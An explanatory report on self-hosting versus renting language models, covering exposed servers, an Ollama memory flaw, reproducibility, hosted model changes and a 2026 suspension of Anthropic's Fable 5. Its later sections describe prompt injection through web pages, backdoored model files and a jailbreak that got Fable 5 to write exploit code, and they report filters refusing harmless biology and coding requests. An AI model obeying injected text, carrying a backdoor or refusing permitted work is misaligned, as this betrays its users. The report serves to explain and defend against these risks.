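Ollama normally accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. The owner can change one setting to use it from another machine, but if no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet may then be able to reach it. Ollama does not require a password by default.

Estimates of how many people have done this range from about 10,000 to 300,000. Censys' *Ollama Drama* put the number at 10,600 in September 2025. Four months later, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, put it at 175,108. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives roughly 300,000, while Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 in July 2026.

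| Source | Date | Open Ollama servers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | A one-day snapshot, minus likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | No method given |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | 32,723 | A search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices |

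Censys first found 21,100 servers. Many looked like honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. A typical decoy appears to run dozens of unrelated services, so Censys removed every machine with more than 45, which cut the total by about half. This cut-off may have removed some real servers or kept some decoys. The Shodan figure may include decoys too.

The project counted the 175,108 servers over almost ten months. More than a third of them appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. The project probably counted some machines several times, because home internet companies often give their customers new addresses. It recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners saw each open server about once a day, then about 24,700 servers were open each day, which agrees well with the 21,100 that Censys found before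 it removed the decoys.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 is nine times what Shodan showed two months later. Owners are unlikely to have disconnected that many servers in that time, so the figure is probably too high for the number open at any one moment. A few tens of thousands, some of them decoys, fits the other counts better.

Counts of open llama.cpp servers vary just as much. The security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 at any given time in March 2025. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) gives 4,234 for 20 April, based on matching page titles and port numbers in the search engine FOFA. The true number is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in a month. Ibrahim and colleagues found 1,221 on Shodan in July 2026.

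### What a stranger can get from an open server

Strangers can't use every server they can reach. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 servers it had found, and about 1,500 answered at least one. A stranger who gets an answer can use the model at the owner's expense, but doesn't automatically see other people's prompts.

Some llama.cpp servers let anyone read the text of prompts through a debugging page, /slots, which the program's developers warn against enabling on a server in real use. UpGuard found the page open on 117 servers. Most of these exposed nothing of value, since 50 showed the same test question about the uncertainty principle and 44 had no recorded prompt. UpGuard found no company data on any of them.

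Three servers, however, ran chatbots for erotic role play. UpGuard checked two of them once a minute for a day and collected 952 different messages, some from scenarios involving children. The people writing to these chatbots probably did not know that strangers could read their messages.

An open server becomes more dangerous if the model can act through other software. In the SentinelLABS scans, 48 per cent of servers advertised *tool calling*, which means the model can ask a program to run code, search files or contact another service. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools and missing passwords the most severe risk it found. If such a server can search a company's documents, a stranger could ask it for a summary of the project plan.

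The 48 per cent overstates how many servers are dangerous in this way. The label only means that the model supports tool calling, as many recent models do whether or not anyone has connected a tool. The scans can't show how many of these servers had access to private files.

### The Ollama memory flaw

Until version 0.17.1, anyone who could reach an Ollama server could copy parts of its memory. Cyera discovered the flaw (CVE-2026-7482) and rated its severity 9.1 out of 10.

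A model file records how much data it contains. When Ollama converted an uploaded model to a different precision, it did not check that number against the data's actual size. If the number was too high, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever came next in its memory into the new model file. According to *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the leaked memory could contain other users' conversations, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and API keys, which programs use as passwords for other services. Cyera adds that if programmers had connected a coding agent to the server, files the agent had read could leak too.

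A flaw that exposes the server's memory can reveal leftover copies of old prompts as well as the prompts being processed, and the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine.

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026 and received a proposed fix on 25 February. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), the fix came out the same day in version 0.17.1, but the release notes did not describe it as a security update. Cyera's researcher warned Ollama the next day that users would not know the update was urgent. He then spent weeks trying to get a catalogue number for the flaw. It became public only in early May, so for more than two months administrators who read the release notes had no particular reason to install the update.

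As of 10 May, NewMaxx knew of no confirmed attacks, but some may have gone unnoticed, because an attack causes no crash and leaves no error in Ollama's logs. NewMaxx advises anyone who ran an older version on a reachable server to assume that the server's keys have leaked and to replace them.

Ollama's FAQ, SentinelLABS and NewMaxx all contradict Cyera's claim that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default. If Cyera were right, almost every user would be at risk. Still, people often expose a server by accident, for instance by running Ollama in a container that forwards its port, or by forgetting to close a temporary tunnel after a demonstration. An employee could also exploit the flaw from inside an office network, where a firewall between the office and the internet would not have stopped them.

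The automatic updater in Ollama's Windows version had a different problem, which also affected people who had never opened their server to anyone. It did not check that downloads came from Ollama, so an attacker who could tamper with the update process could install a program that started every time the user logged in. NewMaxx found no published fix as of 10 May and recommended turning off automatic downloads. Users who follow that advice have to install updates themselves to get fixes like the one in February.

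### What the programs send out by design

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the programs secretly send prompts to anyone. They monitored 205 runs of Ollama for attempts to connect to the outside and found none. LM Studio sent out no prompts in their tests either. These results support both companies' statements that local prompts stay on the device, at least for the tested versions and for plain questions to a local model.

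The programs do contact their makers for other reasons:

| Program | Information about the user | Optional features that send prompts or searches out |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | May collect the app version, request counts and details of model downloads | Cloud models and web search |
| LM Studio | Update checks send the app version, operating system and IP address; model searches send the search words | Paid cloud models and web search |
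| vLLM | Reports hardware and configuration by default | None from its makers |

LM Studio states that its app has no telemetry, meaning no automatic reports on how people use it. The app's update checks still give the company information about users' hardware and software, and its policy lists this as one purpose of the checks. They don't contain prompts, but they may matter to a journalist who wants to hide that she uses a local model at all.

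In its FAQ, Ollama used to answer a plain "No" to the question of whether it receives users' prompts. Now that Ollama also sells cloud models, the answer depends on where the model runs. Ollama promises not to store or train on the prompts that its cloud models process.

Web search is easier to overlook, because the model itself stays on the laptop. Suppose the solicitor asks a local agent whether her client can sue a former business partner. The model reads the letter on her laptop and writes a search query, which may include the partner's name and details of the quarrel. The program sends this query to a search service, then fetches the web pages the model picks from the results. The model may run further searches based on what it finds. The letter file never leaves the laptop, but someone who saw all the queries could work out much of what it says.

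Ollama's own search feature requires an account and sends queries and page addresses to Ollama's servers, according to PocketLLM, another maker of local-model software. LM Studio passes queries to outside search companies, and its promise of zero data retention also covers those companies. If an agent fetches a page directly, the website also receives the user's IP address.

An attacker can also hide instructions for the model in a web page, which is known as *prompt injection*. The instructions might be to include part of the client's letter in the agent's next search or in the next address it opens. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the agent has both the private file and an internet connection. It is safest to give one agent access to client files and a separate agent access to the web.

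### Settings that prevent the leaks

| Leak | What to do |
|---|---|
| Old prompts in memory | Quit the server program after sensitive work, since unloading the model may leave the program running |
| Prompts in LM Studio's log | Set "logSensitiveData" to false in http-server-config.json, restart, and delete the old logs |
| One user restoring another's conversation | Leave llama.cpp's "slot-save-path" option off on shared servers |
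| Timing differences between users | Run a separate server for each team that must not see the others' work, or turn off prompt caching and accept slower answers |
| Strangers reading prompts on llama.cpp | Disable the /slots page |
| Strangers reaching Ollama | Set OLLAMA_HOST to 127.0.0.1:11434 and block port 11434 in the firewall; if colleagues need access, put a login page in front |
| The Ollama memory flaw | Install version 0.17.1 or later, and replace any keys that an exposed older server held |
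| Ollama's cloud models and web search | Set OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 and restart; the log should then show "Ollama cloud disabled: true" |
| LM Studio's cloud models and web search | Don't buy or use the cloud features |
| vLLM's usage reports | Set VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1 |

Many of these settings take a minute to change. Separating the users of a shared server is harder because each extra server needs its own memory for the model. Two teams using the 43 GB Llama file would need 86 GB for the weights alone.

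Someone with very sensitive material can also disconnect the computer from every network. That stops leaks that need a connection, including searches and update checks, but leaves the LM Studio log and the copies in memory. Somebody then has to watch for security fixes and copy them over by hand, which would have been difficult with the Ollama flaw because the release notes didn't indicate that the update was important.

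## Fixing a model version and checking what it does

People who run their own models often say that they can audit them. They may mean that they can identify which model produced an answer, reproduce that answer, look inside the model while it runs, or find out what its developer trained it on. Having the weights helps a great deal with the first three but hardly at all with the last.

| What an auditor wants | Closed model on a hosted service | Own copy of an open-weight model | Own copy of a fully open model |
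|---|---|---|---|
| To know which model ran | Has to trust the provider | Yes, if somebody recorded the file's hash | Yes, on the same condition |
| To repeat an answer | Rarely possible exactly | Yes, with the right settings and the same hardware | As for an open-weight model |
| To inspect the internals | Little or no access | Full access, but the numbers are hard to interpret | As for an open-weight model |
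| To know how the developer trained it | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses | Yes |

### The hash of a file

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same code. An administrator who writes down the hash of a 43 GB model in January can recalculate it in June to check whether the file has changed.

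A model's name identifies a version less reliably than a hash does. Several people may have converted the same Llama model to Q4_K_M with slightly different results, and a name in Ollama's catalogue can point to a new file after an update. Large models come in dozens of files, and the administrator needs a hash for each, including the small files that may hold the prompt template (the markers around the user's words) and the default settings. A GGUF file normally contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers both.

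### A disputed summary

Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own server to draft discharge summaries. In March, the model drafts one that leaves out a woman's penicillin allergy. A doctor signs it, her GP prescribes penicillin, and she has a bad reaction. Her family complains that the allergy was in the notes.

To find out what went wrong, the hospital needs to know much more than the model's name. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) says that researchers who run their own models should report the exact model file and its precision, the serving software and its version, the hardware, the sampling settings, how the template is handled, and any speed optimisations. A hospital also needs a log of prompts and answers.

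| Record | What it settles in this case |
|---|---|
| Hash and quantisation of the model file | Whether the file on the server today wrote the summary |
| Version and options of the serving software | Whether the program shortened or changed the prompt |
| The complete prompt, as the model received it | Whether the allergy reached the model at all |
| Temperature, random seed, penalties and length limits | How far chance affected the wording |
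| Type and number of graphics cards, and whether the server grouped requests | Whether a rerun can match exactly |
| The model's answer and the version the doctor signed | Whether the model or the doctor left the allergy out |

The administrator first checks that the hash matches the one from March, then reads the logged prompt. Perhaps the notes ran to 6,000 tokens, the server had a limit of 4,096, and the software cut off the first page, which mentioned the allergy. In that case, the allergy never reached the model, and the hospital has to fix a setting. If the log had recorded only the doctor's click on "summarise", staff would have blamed the model.

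If the whole text did reach the model, the staff can run the model on it again with the March settings. If the allergy is missing again, they can change one thing at a time, such as moving the allergy to the end of the notes or trying an 8-bit copy of the model. The provider of a hosted service may have retired the model by then.

The log already contains the model's answer, so the hospital doesn't need to rerun the model to show what it wrote. But because the hospital controls the log, the family's lawyer may reasonably ask whether somebody has edited it. One remedy is to send a hash of each day's log to an outside party, which can then detect later changes without seeing any patient's data.

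Keeping the March software unchanged conflicts with installing security fixes like Ollama's in February. The hospital can update the server that doctors use and keep the old version, with all its settings, on a disconnected machine for investigations.

### The same weights in different programs

The serving software belongs in the record because it can change the answers a good deal. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy. They kept the weights at 16 bits, used the same graphics card and prompts, and sent one request at a time. For comparison, they ran each model in Hugging Face's transformers software.

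A small reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.5 per cent of 1,319 school maths problems when run in transformers and 61.9 per cent when run in Ollama. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored ten points lower in Ollama on the same problems. However, each of the three Qwen3 models had scores within 0.4 points of each other across all the programs.

Most of the large gaps came from two of Ollama's defaults. The first penalised the model for repeating words, which is a bad idea in maths because the working has to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. The second added a marker at the start of the prompt, even when the researchers had set Ollama to pass the text on unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Users can correct both defaults if they know about them.

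The remaining differences had no consistent direction. When Pape and colleagues turned off the cache that reuses the beginnings of earlier prompts, the DeepSeek model's score in Ollama on a 198-question science test rose by 3.5 points, or seven more correct answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single program, where swapping only the component that compares tokens with each other changed the text of 39 to 55 per cent of answers. Many of those answers may still have reached the same conclusion.

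Researchers often don't report which program they used to run a model. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that used locally run models and released no code. Only 36 per cent of these papers named the program.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

*Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but on a busy server the answers often differ.

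Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to the order of arithmetic. Computers store these numbers with limited digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). If you add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, you get 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If you do the subtraction first, you get 0.1.

A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics card splits up its sums. A patient's summary can therefore depend on how many other doctors were using the server at that moment, though nothing from their prompts gets into it. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91.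 In another it gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64, so it wrote a different word, which could change everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

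The lab then rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls *batch invariance*. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab's first attempt had taken 55.

Other developers soon reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for SGLang's version. In its tests, 50 trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and always one in the deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown.

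On a shared server, making answers repeatable for some users also slows the service for the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed an exactly repeatable result forced the whole batch into the slow mode and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it, and redoing the tokens that fail. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the extra work with this method is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact repeatability.

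In vLLM, an administrator turns on batch invariance with one setting, VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have verified, including Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Batch invariance also works at higher temperatures if the request includes a fixed random seed.

The hospital has to turn on the batch-invariant mode before the server generates any summary it may later need to reproduce. If the server generated the March summary in the normal mode, reruns in the batch-invariant mode will all give the same answer, but that answer may differ from the one in March.

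It also has to keep the same hardware, because Thinking Machines Lab promises identical results only on the same graphics cards and software versions. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. With weights and calculations in a common 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That is about three problems, since the competition has only 30. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. The length of the model's answers to the competition problems varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition disappeared. Storing the weights in 32 bits would double the memory they need, so Yuan and colleagues store them in 16 bits and use 32 only for the calculations.

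Batching is less of a concern for people who use a model alone on a laptop, because each batch normally contains one request. In Pape and colleagues' tests, which also used single requests, Ollama's scores in maths, science and coding were identical in all twelve repeat runs. The cache of earlier prompts can still change the order of the sums, so it is sensible to restart the program before trying to reproduce an answer.

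### Hosted models that change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that hosted models change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0 per cent of the time in March and 51.1 per cent in June. The June version skipped the requested reasoning, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to about 4. It called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were composite. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

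Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always wrongly answered "prime", while the June version almost always correctly answered "composite". They concluded that OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed the model's behavior and that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability.

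The researchers then added 500 composite numbers, bringing the test to 1,000, and the March version still did well. This is compatible with the critics' findings because the two groups used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, whereas the researchers chose theirs at random, and about 95 per cent of composites in their range have such a factor. The March version could probably spot that 16,450 is even but not that a number is the product of two large primes. The critics were therefore right that it wasn't really testing for primes, though an ordinary user would still have got much worse answers in June, as the researchers said. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the researchers, said it is very difficult to say whether the models were improving or declining in general.

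OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate, dated names, and programmers could keep using the older one for a few months. The study therefore doesn't show that OpenAI changed a version it had promised to keep fixed, but providers can make such changes without telling users. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts these silent updates, which may affect the weights, safety rules or servers, with updates to ordinary software components, which developers number, test and deliberately adopt.

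In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 *endpoints* (each is one model at one provider) and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These always fluctuate a little, so the researchers flagged only large, lasting shifts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. It costs 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

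Over more than four months, the study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It tracked more open-weight models than closed ones, but the difference remains after adjusting for this. If the closed models were those served by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, they had about one suspected change per four years of combined tracking time, compared with about one per year for open-weight models. None of the suspected changes were at OpenAI. A customer who picks an open-weight model for its stability but rents it from a host may therefore get less stability than with a dated version of a closed model.

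The method can't distinguish new weights from new graphics cards, and nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

### One model, many hosts

Hosts of the same open-weight model also differ. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Models tend to give different answers, and 40 answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total, and 92 matched the model they were listed as serving.

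One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. When asked, it usually identified itself as Gemma. It billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which matches Gemma, while Llama would have billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. Another mismatched endpoint was probably serving the right model with its reasoning switched off. Two other mismatches remain unexplained, one of them on the developer Mistral's own service.

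Outright substitution therefore looks rare, but a genuine model can still perform differently across hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B and found that the best scored 9.5 points higher than the worst on a maths competition. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found gaps of tens of points on harder tasks, and higher prices didn't predict better answers. Some hosts may use fewer bits per weight than others, or different settings.

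A provider can also add text to a prompt that the customer never sees. Parikh sent the same one-line question to many models through OpenRouter. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7, so either xAI or OpenRouter was adding lengthy standing instructions. These instructions can change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

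Customers who rent a model can use a downloaded copy to check the host. *DiFR* (2025) describes running the host's answers through a local copy of the weights to see whether it would have picked the same tokens. In a test of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, the scores varied substantially. A poor score suggests that the host uses a different configuration, but not necessarily that its answers are worse. Customers can't check a closed model this way because they have no copy to compare it with.

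### Looking inside a model

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Closed services often return only a summary of this text, or none of it, partly to stop competitors from training on it. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, the working is part of the ordinary output, and the hospital can log all of it. The investigators might find that the model noted the allergy, then dismissed it because a later entry seemed to contradict it.

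They should treat such text as a clue, because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example from the prime-number test, the March version of GPT-4 listed all the primes by which it had to divide 19,997, then correctly answered that the number was prime without doing any of the divisions.

Someone who has the weights can also see the probability of every possible token at each step, which shows where the model was close to writing something else. Most hosted services don't return any probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23 per cent of the OpenRouter endpoints that answered, and for at most 20 tokens at each step. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold them, since researchers have used them to work out part of a closed model's design.

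A model's *activations* are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes a text. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, or change them and watch the effect. Pape and colleagues recorded them to find out why different programs gave different answers. They found that small rounding differences built up over many layers, rather than coming from a single one, until the model picked another token.

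This is useful for research, and closed services almost never offer it to customers. It would help the hospital's investigators little, though, because nobody can yet read a list of activations and explain in plain terms why a model left out an allergy. They will learn more by changing the prompt and running the model again.

### Hidden behaviour and altered copies

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that they are safe. Someone could train a model to have a *backdoor*, meaning that it behaves normally except when a certain phrase appears, and then, for instance, writes code with a security hole. An attacker could upload the altered model under a name similar to the original's.

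Comparing the hash with the one the developer publishes will expose a copy of that kind. It won't help if the developer or somebody working there put the backdoor in. It also doesn't work for most quantised files, because a volunteer's 4-bit conversion never has the same hash as the original. An organisation that cares about this should download the official weights, convert them itself and record both hashes. An auditor who repeats the conversion with the same version of the tool should then get the same file.

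Testing can easily miss a backdoor, since the tester would have to find the trigger by chance, and a person can't detect the backdoor by reading billions of weights. The trigger can also lie outside the prompt, and Pape and colleagues cite two recent security studies in which tiny numerical differences between platforms activated a backdoor. Such a model could pass every test on the auditor's machine and misbehave on the hospital's.

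Even without an attacker, a quantised copy may behave differently from the model its developer tested. Developers usually publish results for the original weights on their own servers, while a 4-bit file on an office computer has different weights and runs on different software. The software alone can affect safety. When Pape and colleagues tried prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs running identical weights. The hospital should therefore test the exact file and program its doctors will use, and repeat the tests after every update.

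### Models with public training data

An auditor who has only the weights can't tell whether the training data included patients' records, a newspaper's articles, or the questions from a medical exam on which the model scores well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition of open-source AI that asks for a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included such a description.

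Some developers publish their training data. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Swiss model Apertus as fully open. An auditor of Apertus, or of the Allen Institute's OLMo, can search the training text for the exam questions, which is impossible with Llama or Kimi K3.

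Someone with the training data and code could in principle train the model again and check whether the weights match. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had tampered with them. LMSYS has done this on a small scale, running additional training twice on an 8-billion-parameter model and getting identical results. Repeating the full training of a large model would take a supercomputer, so in practice a hospital would rely on other people to examine the data.

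A well-documented model isn't always freely downloadable. The Dutch project GPT-NL is building a model from scratch with open code and with training data that others can verify or that its owners contributed. But Ahmed and colleagues expect that its weights won't be freely downloadable from sites like Hugging Face. A Dutch hospital could know far more about GPT-NL's training than about Llama's and still need permission to run GPT-NL.

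## Dependence on a provider's rules and continued service

A customer of a hosted service can use a model only as long as the provider allows it, whereas a Dutch hospital needs permission only to start running GPT-NL. The provider can retire the model, raise the price, change the terms, refuse certain requests, close the account or stop serving a whole country. A government can also order the provider to cut customers off, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

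### Retirements, prices and regional bans

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, some of them because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and none of them could keep a copy because OpenAI had never published the weights.

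A model can also stay available but cost more. In early July 2026, Anthropic's subscribers could use its new model, Claude Fable 5, for up to half of their weekly allowance. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that from 8 July they would have to pay for each use. Anthropic then postponed the change until after 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Subscribers who relied on the model had a few days to decide whether to pay extra for it.

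New terms can also prevent a customer from using a model. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule applied to Fable 5, so a firm whose contracts forbid such storage could not use the model without an exception.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A company in Hong Kong can still run OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on its own server, because their weights are public.

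### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work and made Fable 5 available to everyone, with filters that sent risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told Trump administration officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An export control directive followed at 5.21 p.m., and by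 about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the US *deemed export* rule, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe explains that this is why nationality mattered more than location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

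The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed anonymous reports that officials had a China-linked group in mind. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the finding seriously and either fixing the problem or pausing access.

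Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them.

Anthropic later tested this last claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The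 Kimi models are open-weight, so if Anthropic's result is right, an attacker could have had the same help from a downloaded model that no order could switch off.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks this defence fits badly with Anthropic's marketing, which presents the model as uniquely dangerous. Both claims can be true, since a bypass may unlock a model's routine abilities but not its dangerous ones. Still, a company that advertises a model's hacking skill should expect governments to take an interest.

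### The conditions of return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised to let officials test its most capable new models and their safeguards before release.

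The restored service was stricter than before. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained within days that the model had got worse and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic had started with a very broad biology filter to release the model sooner, and later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses.

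### What customers did for 19 days

Most programmers went back to the previous model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding agent had labelled their public changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with the name of the model. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 per cent of these changes were labelled Fable 5. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9 per cent, and 74.6 per cent were labelled Opus 4.8.

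Losing the better model made little measurable difference. Hua measured the share of proposed changes that projects accepted within seven days, and compared its trend with the trend for 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. The 297 developers didn't slow down either: they each proposed 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

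Acceptance is a weak measure of good work. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers had accepted 95 per cent themselves, usually within half an hour. More than 90 per cent of changes were accepted before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to improve the rate. Fable 5 may have saved time or produced better code without raising the acceptance rate.

After Fable 5 returned, it was named in only 26.9 per cent of the group's changes, perhaps because of the usage cap and stricter filters. Many of these developers seem to have found Opus 4.8 good enough.

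Others had more trouble. A project by a writer at the hardware site ServeTheHome "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at it. According to Fortune (2026), British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access.

Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* tells company boards, without giving evidence, that falling back on another model from the same provider is rarely enough. Hua's figures suggest that it was enough for everyday coding, but these customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and still had the model they had used the week before. An order that covered all of Anthropic's models, or that disrupted a system a hospital had spent a year building, would do far more damage than this one.

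### Work that the filters block

A provider's usage rules can also block legitimate work while the service is running normally. This often happens to security researchers, because the search for a vulnerability starts the same way whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

Anthropic says its filters deliberately block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a search for vulnerabilities, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin makes the filters harder to get around, because someone who tricks them slightly only gets through with harmless requests in the margin. However, users whose harmless requests fall within the margin are refused.

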